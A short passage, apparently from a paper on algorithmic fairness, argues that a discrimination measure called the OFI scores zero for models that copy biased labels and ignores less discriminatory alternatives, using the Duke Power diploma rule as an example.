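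The OFI is a reliable sign of discrimination only if the labels reflect what people deserved. Like other measures of amplification, it is 0 for a model that copies discriminatory decisions exactly. If Duke Power had labelled people as qualified according to whether they had a diploma, its diploma rule would also have scored 0. To use the legal defence, an employer must show that a test is related to the job, but using the OFI means assuming that it is. The formula also leaves out alternatives, so an accurate test scores 0 even if the employer refused an equally effective one with a smaller impact.
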